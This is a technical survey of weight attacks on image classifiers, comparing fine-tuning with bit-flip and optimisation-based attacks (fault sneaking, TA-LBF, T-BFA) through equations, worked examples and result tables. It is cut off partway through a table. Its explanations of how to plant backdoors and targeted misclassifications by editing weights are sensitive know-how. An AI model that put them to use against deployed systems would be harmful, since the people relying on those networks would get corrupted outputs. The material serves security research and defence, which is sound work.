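# Fine-tuning as a weight attack on trained neural networks, compared with optimisation-based attacks

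## How changing a network's weights can be an attack

A weight attack makes a trained neural network misbehave by changing its weights, also called parameters. These are the stored numbers that determine how the network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples, and the network's owner normally leaves them unchanged once training ends. Someone who can alter them later can make the network give wrong answers to ordinary inputs.

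Two better-known kinds of attack do not modify the weights directly. In an adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and adds a small disturbance to the input at the time of use. In data poisoning, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training set so that training corrupts the network. The aim is often a backdoor: the network answers normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it output the attacker's chosen class. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these attacks from weight attacks by what the attacker modifies and when. Adversarial attacks modify test samples at the time of use, data poisoning modifies training data during training, and weight attacks modify model parameters after deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the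 taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists evasion, data poisoning and model poisoning separately, and classifies model poisoning as a supply-chain attack as well.

Backdoors don't fit neatly into one category of attack, because an attacker can plant one either by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) edit the weights of networks already in use, and argue that researchers had paid this method far less attention than poisoning. The changed weights make the network respond to a trigger, which someone still has to add to an input later. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a hybrid, in which attackers prepare a network that looks harmless until a single flipped bit switches the backdoor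 on. This isn't purely a weight attack, because the attacker controls the training as well as the weights.

A defender who filters inputs will find nothing unusual when the attack is in the weights, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out in its survey of attacks that slow networks down, and removing the change may take costly fine-tuning or retraining.

### Three levels of write access

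Write access is what an attacker can change in the stored weights. It ranges from a few bits to all the weights, and much of the disagreement about which attacks are practical arises because people assume different levels of access.

At the lowest level, the attacker flips a few bits in the memory of a machine running the network, for instance with a laser or by rowhammer (rapid repeated access to neighbouring memory rows). Each flip takes time and may expose the attacker, so attackers want to use as few as possible. Papers differ in how much control over the flips they assume the attacker has. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, assume an attacker who can flip any chosen bit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, note that real attackers do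 not fully control the number or position of the flips, and by default they assume an attacker who can alter only one parameter. A result such as "six flips suffice" therefore means that the attack would work if the attacker could make those six flips.

An attacker can also replace the model file. Weights usually travel from developer to user as a file, and whoever can swap that file can change every weight at once. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) places this in a separate phase, after training and before deployment, distinct from attacks on a model already running on a device. The attacker faces no physical limit on how many bits to flip, but the new file has to pass whatever checks the recipient runs, and the obvious check is accuracy on ordinary inputs. Keeping the changes small doesn't help against a checksum from a trusted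 original, which would catch even one changed bit. However, *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), which treats publicly available pre-trained models as the main risk, adds that small changes can be hard to tell apart from the rounding errors that hardware introduces anyway, so even this attacker has some reason to keep them small.

At the top level, the attacker has all the weights and runs a private copy of the model, for example one that its developer released for download. The attacker doesn't have to reach a victim's memory or fool a recipient, and the copy only has to stay good enough for the attacker's own purposes.

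An attacker's write access is separate from their knowledge of the network. The attacker in *T-BFA* (2020), a bit-flip method, knows the weights and their gradients and has some test data, but can change only selected bits and cannot alter the inputs. Most work on bit flipping similarly assumes that the attacker has full read access but can change very few bits.

### Fine-tuning and constrained search

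Training works by gradient descent. A loss function $L(w)$ measures how wrong the network's answers are with weights $w$. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a little the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Fine-tuning is more of the same, starting from a network that someone has already trained. To use it as an attack, one gives the chosen image the attacker's label instead of the true one and runs the steps until the network agrees. Nothing in the procedure limits how many weights move or how far, unless the attacker adds a limit.

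An optimisation-based attack writes the limits down first. The 2021 attack of Bai and colleagues is a clear case. Let $b$ be the original bits of the weights under attack and $\hat{b}$ the new ones. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat{b}} \; L_1(\hat{b}) + \lambda L_2(\hat{b}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{b} \in \{0,1\}^n, \;\; d_H(b,\hat{b}) \le k.$$

The first term, $L_1$, is computed on the attacked image. It falls to zero once the score of the target class is high enough and the score of the true class is low enough, each by a set margin. The second term, $L_2$, is the ordinary classification error on a small set of clean, labelled images (auxiliary images), and it discourages changes to the network's other predictions. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The Hamming distance, $d_H$, counts the positions at which the old and new bits differ, so the attacker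 may flip at most $k$ bits.

This is awkward to solve directly because a bit can only be 0 or 1, so it can't change in small steps. The optimisation-based attack instead lets each bit vary continuously between 0 and 1 and updates the bits by gradient descent, with penalties that push each one back to 0 or 1 and keep the number of flips within the limit. Fine-tuning also minimises a loss by gradient descent, but without these two constraints. Removing them from the attack would leave fine-tuning on one mislabelled image and a handful of clean ones.

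Other attacks fall in between. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) searches step by step for the fewest bit flips that do the most damage to overall accuracy, and has no target class. The backdoor attack in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* uses projected gradient descent, which takes a normal gradient step and then pulls the weights back inside a permitted region. One could fairly call this constrained fine-tuning.

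If fine-tuning does worse than a constrained search, the cause may be fine-tuning's lack of a limit, or it may be another difference between the two runs, such as the clean images available to each.

### The three measures

Researchers usually score a weight attack on three numbers.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the changed network assigns to the attacker's class. Bai and colleagues measure it differently for two kinds of attack, so the percentages aren't comparable. In the first kind, they run 1,000 separate attacks, each meant to misclassify one particular image, so 98% means that 20 attacks failed. In the second, which uses a trigger, they change the network once and test it on every test image with the trigger added, so 98% describes a single changed network.

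Post-attack accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the changed network's accuracy on ordinary, unattacked inputs. It means little without the original network's accuracy for comparison, since a result of 88% could mean no loss or a drop from 95%. The 2021 paper excludes both the attacked image and the auxiliary images from this measurement. Excluding the auxiliary images is sensible because the attack has already used them to protect accuracy.

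The bit-flip count is the number of stored bits that differ between the original and the changed weights. It depends only on these two sets of weights, not on the number of gradient steps between them.

A high success rate, preserved accuracy and a low bit-flip count are each easy to achieve alone. A network that outputs the target class for every input has a perfect success rate but is useless, while changing nothing preserves accuracy with zero flips. How much each criterion matters also depends on the attacker's write access. The bit-flip count is decisive for an attacker who flips bits in memory. An attacker who replaces the file can nearly ignore it but still has to care about accuracy.

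### What a change costs in bits

The number of bits that must be flipped to change a weight depends on how the weight is stored, and a larger change does not always require more flips.

Most work on bit-level attacks targets quantised networks, which store each weight as a small integer, commonly of 4 or 8 bits. Each layer has a fixed step size $\Delta$, and the actual weight is the stored integer times $\Delta$. The integers are in two's complement. In an 8-bit integer, the bits are worth, from left to right, −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the integer is the sum of the values whose bit is 1, so it ranges from −128 to 127. The leftmost bit acts as the sign bit because only its value is negative.

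Raising an eight-bit weight from 63 to 64 changes seven of its bits, from 00111111 to 01000000, but moves the weight by only one step. Flipping only the sign bit of a weight stored as 5 changes 00000101 to 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, so a single flip moves the weight by 128 steps.

| Stored value before | Stored value after | Change in steps | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 (00111111) | 64 (01000000) | +1 | 7 |
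| −1 (11111111) | 0 (00000000) | +1 | 8 |
| 4 (00000100) | 5 (00000101) | +1 | 1 |
| 5 (00000101) | −123 (10000101) | −128 | 1 |

A one-step increase flips the most bits when the weight crosses zero from below, and trained networks have many weights close to zero. The average over all 255 possible one-step increases is just under two flips. A method that raises a thousand weights by one step each should therefore flip roughly two thousand bits, whereas a method that changes one weight drastically may need only a single flip. Rounding reduces the number of flips for fine-tuning, because its result has to be rounded to whole steps before storage, and a weight that moved by less than half a step returns to its original value.

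Attacks designed to flip few bits often flip the sign bit. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran three published bit-flip attacks thousands of times and recorded which weights changed. In 8-bit networks, 80.4% of the 158,310 changed weights had their sign bit flipped, and no weight had more than four bits flipped. Because these attacks limit their flips, the figures don't show how fine-tuning changes weights.

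Quantisation also limits the damage that one bit flip can do. Unquantised networks commonly use a 32-bit floating-point format, in which some bits encode an exponent. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) give the example of 0.15625, which becomes $1.25 \times 2^{125}$ when the highest exponent bit flips. They call a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits can cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about half of all parameters in the floating-point networks were vulnerable, compared with 1–2% after the weights were quantised or reduced to single bits. A random flip in a quantised network will therefore usually do little, so an attacker has to choose which bits to flip.

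### How a change spreads to other images

Choosing a good weight change is hard because every image goes through the same weights. The last layer of a classifier is the simplest example. The earlier layers reduce each image to a list of numbers, called its features. Each class has its own list of weights, and its score, or logit, is the sum of each weight multiplied by the corresponding feature. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

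Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with 4-bit weights in which the two logits start at 0 and −0.14. Flipping the sign bit of one last-layer weight changes its stored value from −1 to 7. This raises the second logit to 1, so the network predicts the second class instead of the first. The flip's effect on other inputs depends on their features.

Suppose the attacked image has features (2, 1, 1) and another image, which should keep its label, has features (1, 2, 0). The attacker wants to raise the target class's logit for the first image. The gradient of that logit with respect to the class's weights is the feature list, so a gradient-style step adds a multiple of the features to the weights, say 0.1 × (2, 1, 1) = (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). This raises the logit for the attacked image by 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6. It also raises the logit for the other image by 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, two-thirds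 as much, although the attacker didn't intend to affect that image.

The attacker can instead leave the first two weights alone and raise only the third by 0.6. The attacked image still gains 0.6, but the other image gains nothing because it has a zero in that position.

| Change to the target class's weights | Weights changed | Gain for attacked image | Gain for other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), gradient-style step | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
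| (0, 0, 0.6), third weight only | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.26, −0.13, 0.21), chosen with the other image in view | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Changing fewer weights is one way to avoid spill-over, and the third row shows another. An attacker who has the clean image can change all three weights in a direction where the effects on that image cancel. Fine-tuning can do this too if its loss includes the clean image. A plain gradient step spills over because it doesn't take the clean image into account, not because of how many weights it changes.

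Counting changed bits favours the bit-level attack even more. Suppose the step size $\Delta$ is 0.1 and the three weights are stored as 6, 7 and 1. The gradient-style step changes them to 8, 8 and 2, which takes nine bit flips. Flipping a single bit of the third weight changes 1 to 9 and raises the attacked image's logit by 0.8, which is more than the attacker needs, but the excess does the attacker no harm. These starting values favour the bit-level attack. If all three weights are stored as 4, the gradient-style step takes only three flips, while the bit-level attack still takes one.

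Spill-over doesn't always cause a wrong answer. If the other image's correct class was ahead by more than 0.4, the network still classifies that image correctly. The attack therefore lowers accuracy only on images that were close enough to the decision boundary.

Real features rarely separate images as cleanly as the zero in this example. A last layer often receives several hundred features, and most images share many of them to some degree. In many common designs features are never negative, so a step along one image's features can only raise another image's target logit or leave it unchanged. An attacker can cancel this effect for some images, but with 512 features can keep the target logit exactly constant for at most 511 images with independent features while raising it for the attacked one. A deployed network will process far more images than that. The 2021 attack by Bai and colleagues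 flips 5.57 bits on average and uses auxiliary images to protect the network's other answers, but it still lowers the accuracy of an 8-bit network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 92.16% to 88.20%.

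## The fault sneaking attack and its set of clean images (2019)

Spill-over onto other images was already the main difficulty for the earliest weight attacks. In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) proposed the single bias attack, which doesn't account for spill-over, and the gradient descent attack, which is designed to limit it.

The single bias attack changes one stored number. Each class in the last layer usually has a bias, a constant that the network adds to the class's logit for every image. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version in which the attacker raises the target class's bias until the network gives the chosen image that label. If the true class's logit is 3 higher than the target's, an increase of slightly more than 3 is enough. But the target class's logit rises by the same amount on every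 other image, so the network also mislabels every image on which the target class trailed by 3 or less.

The attacker can also change a bias in an earlier layer, but according to Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, the change must be severe and this works only in networks that use the ReLU activation function. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so it doesn't limit the effect of a very large bias, whereas a sigmoid, an older activation function, never outputs more than 1.

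The gradient descent attack starts much like fine-tuning on one mislabelled image. *SNIFF* (2020) likens it to the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making adversarial images, except that the attacker changes the network's parameters instead of its input. This alters far too many parameters, so a compression step follows. The attacker sets the smallest change back to zero, checks that the image still gets the wrong label, and repeats until no more changes can be removed without losing that label.

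Compression reduces the number of changes, but it selects them by size and not by their effect on other images. In the earlier example, the gradient-style step was (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). If the attacker needs a gain of only 0.5 on the attacked image, they can drop either of the 0.1 changes. Dropping the second cuts the unwanted gain on the other image from 0.4 to 0.2, while dropping the third leaves it at 0.4. Because the two changes are the same size, the compression rule does not favour dropping the second.

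Dumont and colleagues say the attack alters around a thousand weights, depending on the layer, and still needs to alter hundreds on a typical CIFAR-10 network. They also repeat an objection from later work on bit flips, that the 2017 experiments used floating-point networks rather than the sturdier quantised ones. The experiments ran entirely in software, and *DeepLaser* (2018) treats it as an open question whether anyone could make such changes physically.

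### Adding clean images to the objective

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, put the concern for other images into the search itself. Their attacker knows the whole network, including where each parameter sits in memory, and can set any parameter to any value that the number format allows. The attacker has $R$ images with correct labels $l_i$. The first $S$ of them should move to target labels $t_i$, and the other $R-S$ should keep the labels they have. If $\delta$ is the change to the parameters, the attacker solves

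$$\min_{\delta} \; D(\delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{S} c_i \, g(x_i, t_i) + \sum_{i=S+1}^{R} c_i \, g(x_i, l_i).$$

$D$ measures the size of the change, and the numbers $c_i$ set how much each image matters relative to it. The penalty $g$ compares logits:

$$g(x, y) = \max\Big(\max_{j \ne y} Z_j(x) - Z_y(x), \; 0\Big),$$

where $Z_j(x)$ is the changed network's logit for class $j$. If the wanted class has a logit of 2 and the best of the others has 5, the penalty is 3. It falls to zero once the wanted class draws level.

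This objective has no hard cap like the $k$ flips in the 2021 attack of Bai and colleagues, so the search trades the size of the change against the penalties. It also has no safety margin, so a clean image adds no penalty as long as its correct class stays on top, even if the attack has used up nearly all of that class's lead. A similar image outside the attacker's set that began with a slightly smaller lead may then get the wrong label.

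Zhao and colleagues offer two choices for $D$. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the parameters that change. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the magnitude of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### The alternating solution

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of changed parameters. Each parameter adds 1 to the count as soon as it moves at all, and still adds only 1 however far it moves, so the gradient is no help in reducing the count. Zhao and colleagues instead use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique from the mid-1970s that splits a hard problem into easier parts and solves them in turn.

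The attacker keeps two copies of the change, $\delta$ and $z$, which must agree by the end. $\delta$ handles the images, and $z$ handles the size of the change. $s$ is the running total of the differences between them, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the method pushes them to agree. Each round has three steps.

1. Update $z$, making it small while keeping it close to $v = \delta - s$. With the $\ell_0$ norm, each entry is a separate decision: keeping it costs 1, and setting it to zero costs $\frac{\rho}{2} v_i^2$. An entry therefore survives only if $v_i^2 > 2/\rho$. If $\rho$ were 200, every change of 0.1 or less would go to zero.
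2. Update $\delta$, moving it to reduce the penalties on the images while keeping it close to $z + s$.
3. Add $z - \delta$ to $s$, so that a disagreement that persists pulls harder in the next round.

The second step has no exact solution for a neural network, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the penalties by their gradients. This gives

$$\delta^{k+1} = \frac{1}{\alpha R + \rho}\Big(\rho\,(z^{k+1} + s^k) + \alpha R\,\delta^k - \sum_{i=1}^{R} \nabla g_i\Big),$$

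where $g_i$ is the weighted penalty on image $i$ and $\alpha$ controls the step size. Setting $\rho$ to zero removes the pull towards the small copy, and what remains is

$$\delta^{k+1} = \delta^k - \frac{1}{\alpha R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \nabla g_i.$$

This is plain gradient descent, or fine-tuning, on $S$ mislabelled images and $R-S$ clean ones. The constrained attack differs only by adding a pull towards $z + s$.

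The fault sneaking attack also uses ADMM to prune its changes in every round, whereas Liu and colleagues' 2017 attack prunes only a finished change. Pruning in every round means the remaining parameters can make up for the changes just removed.

Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that ADMM converges at a good rate. Such proofs generally assume a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neither a neural network's loss nor a count of changed parameters is convex, so the attack is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

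### How many parameters change

The experiments use two networks of the same design, one trained on MNIST with 99.5% accuracy and one on CIFAR-10 with 79.5%. Making the MNIST network misclassify a single image, with no clean images to protect ($S=R=1$), required changing 14,016 parameters in the first fully connected layer but only 222 of the 2,010 in the last. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the last layer's more direct influence on the output, and they attack only that layer from then on.

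Zhao and colleagues also tried changing only the biases in that layer. Changing two biases was enough for one image and changing four was enough for two images, but with four images the attack failed completely. Changing the biases shifts the logits of every image by the same amounts, so it can't raise class 3 relative to class 7 for one image and lower it for another. The single bias attack has the same weakness, and they found no way to extend it to several images with different targets.

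Minimising the count and minimising the magnitude gave clearly different changes on MNIST:

| Images attacked ($S$) and total ($R$) | Parameters changed, $\ell_0$ version | Parameters changed, $\ell_2$ version | Magnitude, $\ell_0$ version | Magnitude, $\ell_2$ version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1,026 | 1,431 | 863 | 393 |
| 5 of 10 | 1,208 | 1,432 | 804 | 344 |
| 5 of 20 | 1,606 | 1,964 | 498 | 226 |

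The $\ell_0$ version changed 16–28% fewer parameters than the $\ell_2$ version but moved them more than twice as far in total. This is because the first ADMM step with the $\ell_2$ norm shrinks all the changes by the same factor, so it doesn't select particular parameters to leave unchanged.

Even the smaller counts are large for an attacker who has to flip bits in memory. The attack on one image changes more than half of the last layer's parameters, and each change needs at least one bit flip. The attack therefore needs over a thousand flips, whereas the 2021 attack by Bai and colleagues needed fewer than six, though on a different network.

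Requiring the attack to preserve the labels of nine clean images raised the number of parameters it changed for a single attacked image from 222 to 1,026. On MNIST, though, the number tended to fall as $R$ grew from 200 to 1,000, at least when $S$ was 4 or less. The search probably stopped short of the minimum when it had fewer images to guide it. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that a network that has to preserve more labels must stay closer to the original. But a change that preserves the labels of 1,000 images also preserves those of any 200 among them, so the smallest change that works for the 200 can't be larger than the smallest for the 1,000.

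### What the clean images do for accuracy

Zhao and colleagues then varied $S$ and $R$ and measured accuracy on the whole test set. $R$ includes the attacked images, so with $S=16$ and $R=50$, 34 of the images are clean.

| Total images ($R$) | MNIST, $S=1$ | MNIST, $S=4$ | MNIST, $S=16$ | CIFAR-10, $S=1$ | CIFAR-10, $S=4$ | CIFAR-10, $S=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 64.7% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 44.9% | 18.3% |
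| 100 | 96.9% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 55.8% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 95.9% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

With 16 attacked images, raising $R$ from 50 to 1,000 lifts accuracy from 29.7% to 96.9% on MNIST and from 18.3% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10. The lower CIFAR-10 figure is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The attack has the same preference for small changes in every case, so that preference does little by itself to protect accuracy. With too few clean images, even this constrained attack severely reduces the network's accuracy, as one might have expected unrestricted fine-tuning to do.

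Even changing the label of one image, with 49 clean images used to protect the model's other classifications, lowers accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on MNIST and 21.8 on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy seems to depend more on the absolute number of clean images than on the number per attacked image. The settings with one attacked image out of 50, two out of 100 and four out of 200 all have 49 clean images for each attacked one. Across these three settings, accuracy still rises from 85.2% to 86.6% and then 95.4% on MNIST, and from 57.7% to 68.7% and then 69.6% on CIFAR-10.

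A plausible reason is that the number of features limits how many images an attacker can cancel spill-over for. The last layer here receives 200 features (its 2,010 parameters are 200 weights and one bias for each of ten classes). The 49 clean images therefore leave at least 151 independent directions in which the search is unconstrained, and the test images have components in those directions.

On CIFAR-10 with $R=100$, accuracy is slightly higher with two attacked images (68.7%) than with one (67.5%), so the figures evidently vary by a point or so between settings, and small differences deserve little weight. Adding clean images raises accuracy by far more than that, but the gains largely stop at 500. With one attacked image, going from 500 to 1,000 adds 0.1 points on MNIST and nothing on CIFAR-10.

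### The comparison with the 2017 attack

The fault sneaking attack lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 in its best setting, with one attacked image and $R=1{,}000$. Zhao and colleagues report losses of 3.86 and 2.35 points for the 2017 attack in its best case, and present the difference as a benefit of their method.

The accuracy table suggests that much of the benefit comes from the clean images. With $R=200$, the fault sneaking attack lowers accuracy by 2.8 points on MNIST, still less than the 2017 attack does, but by 7.2 points on CIFAR-10, about three times as much as the 2017 attack. Zhao and colleagues say the experimental settings were the same but don't say how many clean images, if any, the 2017 attack had. A fair test of the two search methods would give both the same images. Bai and colleagues later ran both attacks alongside fine-tuning.

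### The limit of about ten images

When Zhao and colleagues attacked fewer than ten images at once, nearly all of the images got their target labels. When they attacked more than ten, the number of successful misclassifications stayed at around ten, so the success rate fell. The attacks with $S=16$ therefore partly failed, and the 96.9% accuracy on MNIST was achieved with roughly ten labels changed rather than sixteen.

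Zhao and colleagues interpret this limit as a tolerance of the network itself, at least when the attacker changes only the last layer. But the number of parameters allows a higher limit, since a layer with 200 features can in principle give any labels to 200 images whose feature vectors are linearly independent. The limit may instead come from the search, which also has to keep the change small.

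A later attack had much more success with a different kind of target. *Optimized Parameter Search Approach for Weight Modification Attack Targeting Deep Learning Models* (2022) groups similar inputs into clusters and uses gradients to pick the weights that matter most for one cluster. The attack cut accuracy on the chosen cluster from 100% to between 0 and 2.7%, while the network still classified the remaining data well. This task is easier because similar inputs share features, so one change can affect them all, and because the attacker only needs wrong answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues wanted a particular wrong answer for each image.

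### Where the clean images come from

Zhao and colleagues say they don't assume the attacker knows the training or test data, since users of a system usually can't get it. But their method needs up to 1,000 correctly labelled images, and they don't say where they got the images for their experiments or where a real attacker would get them.

Whether the images came from the test set affects how far to trust the accuracy figures. If they did, then with $R=1{,}000$ the attack was explicitly protecting about a tenth of the 10,000 test images. That can't explain the main result. Going from 50 to 1,000 images would protect 950 more test images, which could add at most 9.5 points, but accuracy with 16 attacked images rose by 67.2 points on MNIST and 58.1 on CIFAR-10. The overlap could matter for the comparison with the 2017 attack, where the gap is only 3.06 points on MNIST and 1.35 on CIFAR-10.

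For a real attacker, labels are easier to get than suitable images. The attack aims to leave the network's other answers unchanged, so an attacker who has the whole network can run the network on any suitable image and use its answer as the label. The images still have to resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Handwritten digits are easy to collect, but 500 suitable medical scans may not be. Later attacks that flip far fewer bits still need such a set. For example, the method in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) takes a set of labelled auxiliary images as input.

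An attacker can leave clean images out of the objective and instead keep the new weights close to the original ones. *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, by Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), does this for logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a spam filter as the example. Their loss has one term for the messages that should get through and another for the squared distance between the old and new weights. If 10,000 steps don't produce the wanted labels, they weaken the distance term by a tenth and continue. Their attacker is a cloud provider who trained the model and knows the training set, but the loss doesn't use that data. They report a reasonable loss of accuracy as long as the number of target samples is limited.

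## Fine-tuning against five targeted attacks on single images (2021)

In 2021, Bai and colleagues compared fine-tuning with five attacks on the same quantised networks: the gradient descent and fault sneaking attacks, two published bit-flip attacks and a new attack of their own. Fine-tuning nearly always produced the wrong label they wanted, but it flipped far more bits than any other method and usually lost the most accuracy. They concluded that fine-tuning is "infeasible" as an attack and blamed its low accuracy on the absence of the training data. The flip counts support this conclusion for an attacker who has to flip bits in memory. Their explanation for the low accuracy is weaker, because an attack that used no clean data kept more accuracy.

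### The set-up

The experiments use ResNet and VGG, two standard designs for image classifiers. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 classify CIFAR-10, while ResNet-18 and a second VGG-16 classify ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Bai and colleagues stored each network at both 8 and 4 bits per weight, which gives eight settings.

They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, one at a time. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 images for each of the ten target classes, and for ImageNet they used 20 images for each of 50 target classes. No image already belonged to its target class.

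Every method received auxiliary images, 128 on CIFAR-10 and 512 on ImageNet, except the gradient descent attack, which doesn't use any. Fine-tuning changed only the last layer.

The gradient descent and fault sneaking attacks were originally for unquantised networks, so Bai and colleagues combined them with quantisation-aware training, which accounts for the rounding of weights during the gradient steps. They don't mention a similar adaptation for fine-tuning. TBT, one of the two published bit-flip attacks, adds a trigger to the image as well as changing the weights, so its figures are less comparable with the rest.

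### How TA-LBF chooses which bits to flip

The new attack is called TA-LBF, for "targeted attack with limited bit-flips" (the 2022 extension renames it SSA). It minimises $L_1 + \lambda L_2$ while flipping at most $k$ bits, and it changes only the last-layer weights of two classes, the image's true class $s$ and the target class $t$. Let $z_s$ and $z_t$ be the changed network's logits for these classes on the attacked image, and let $m$ be the highest logit that the original network gave to any class other than $s$. The loss on the attacked image is

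$$L_1 = \max(m - z_t + \delta, \; 0) + \max(z_s - m + \delta, \; 0),$$

where $\delta$ is the safety margin.

Suppose an image shows a dog, and its original logits are 9 for dog, 6 for cat and 2 for ship. If the attacker wants "ship", $m$ is 6. With a margin of 3, the loss starts at (6 − 2 + 3) + (9 − 6 + 3) = 13 and reaches zero once the logit for ship is at least 9 and the logit for dog is at most 3. There is no need to track the logit for cat, which stays at 6 because the weights for cat don't change.

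To let the bits vary continuously, Bai and colleagues treat the $n$ bits as a point in $n$-dimensional space and replace the requirement that every bit be 0 or 1 with two smoother ones:

$$\hat{b} \in \{0,1\}^n \iff \hat{b} \in [0,1]^n \;\text{ and }\; \lVert \hat{b} - \tfrac{1}{2} \rVert_2^2 = \tfrac{n}{4}.$$

The point must lie in a box whose sides run from 0 to 1, and on a sphere with the same centre and squared radius $n/4$. Each coordinate in the box is at most ½ from the centre, so the squared distances add up to $n/4$ only if every coordinate is exactly ½ away, which makes it 0 or 1. With two bits, the box is a square and the sphere is the circle through its four corners, so they meet only at those corners.

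The limit on bit flips also becomes smooth, because the number of bits that differ between two strings of 0s and 1s equals the squared Euclidean distance between them.

TA-LBF then uses ADMM, as the fault sneaking attack does. Each round clips one copy of the bits to the box, rescales another copy onto the sphere, and takes five gradient steps that reduce the loss while pulling the bits towards both copies. This pull starts at a strength of 0.0001 and grows by 1% a round, reaching about 2 after 1,000 rounds. The early rounds are therefore close to ordinary gradient descent on the bits. In the two runs that Bai and colleagues plot, the loss first drops clearly, then rises a little as the growing pull forces the bits to 0 or 1. They note that the method is not guaranteed to converge, although both plotted runs finished within the limit of 2,000 rounds.

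### T-BFA's one-bit-at-a-time search

The other published bit-flip attack, *T-BFA*, flips one bit per round. It calculates the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to every bit and picks, in each layer, the bit with the largest gradient that can still flip in the direction that should lower the loss. It then tries each layer's candidate and keeps only the flip that lowers the loss most. It repeats this until the attack succeeds or stalls, with no fixed limit on the number of flips, though it usually needs few.

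T-BFA aims to make a network misclassify whole classes of images. One version sends every image to the target class, another sends one source class there regardless of what happens to the rest, and a "stealthy" version does the same while trying to keep the other classes correctly classified. Bai and colleagues used the stealthy version, which has a harder task than misclassifying one image. In the T-BFA paper's tests on CIFAR-10, the stealthy version could flip bits in any layer, but all the bits it flipped were in the last one. Bai and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to the last layer, so it could still change the layer where the stealthy version had made all its flips in those tests.

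### Success rates and bit flips

Fine-tuning had no trouble getting the wrong label. Its success rate was 100% in six of the eight settings:

| Attack success rate (%) | Fine-tuning | TBT | T-BFA | Fault sneaking | Gradient descent | TA-LBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4-bit | 100.0 | 96.0 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
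| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8-bit | 98.7 | 51.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 94.5 | 62.4 | 96.2 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 100.0 | 99.9 | 79.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 4-bit | 100.0 | 99.8 | 80.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 100.0 | 99.2 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 4-bit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

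The bit-flip counts are a different matter:

| Bits flipped (average) | Fine-tuning | TBT | T-BFA | Fault sneaking | Gradient descent | TA-LBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 1,508 | 247 | 9.91 | 186 | 26.83 | 5.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4-bit | 392 | 118 | 8.80 | 76.83 | 14.08 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8-bit | 11,299 | 599 | 14.53 | 254 | 21.54 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 2,271 | 266 | 11.23 | 75.03 | 10.31 | 6.26 |
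| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 277,424 | 577 | 24.57 | 441 | 18.54 | 7.37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 4-bit | 135,855 | 271 | 24.79 | 158 | 11.45 | 7.96 |
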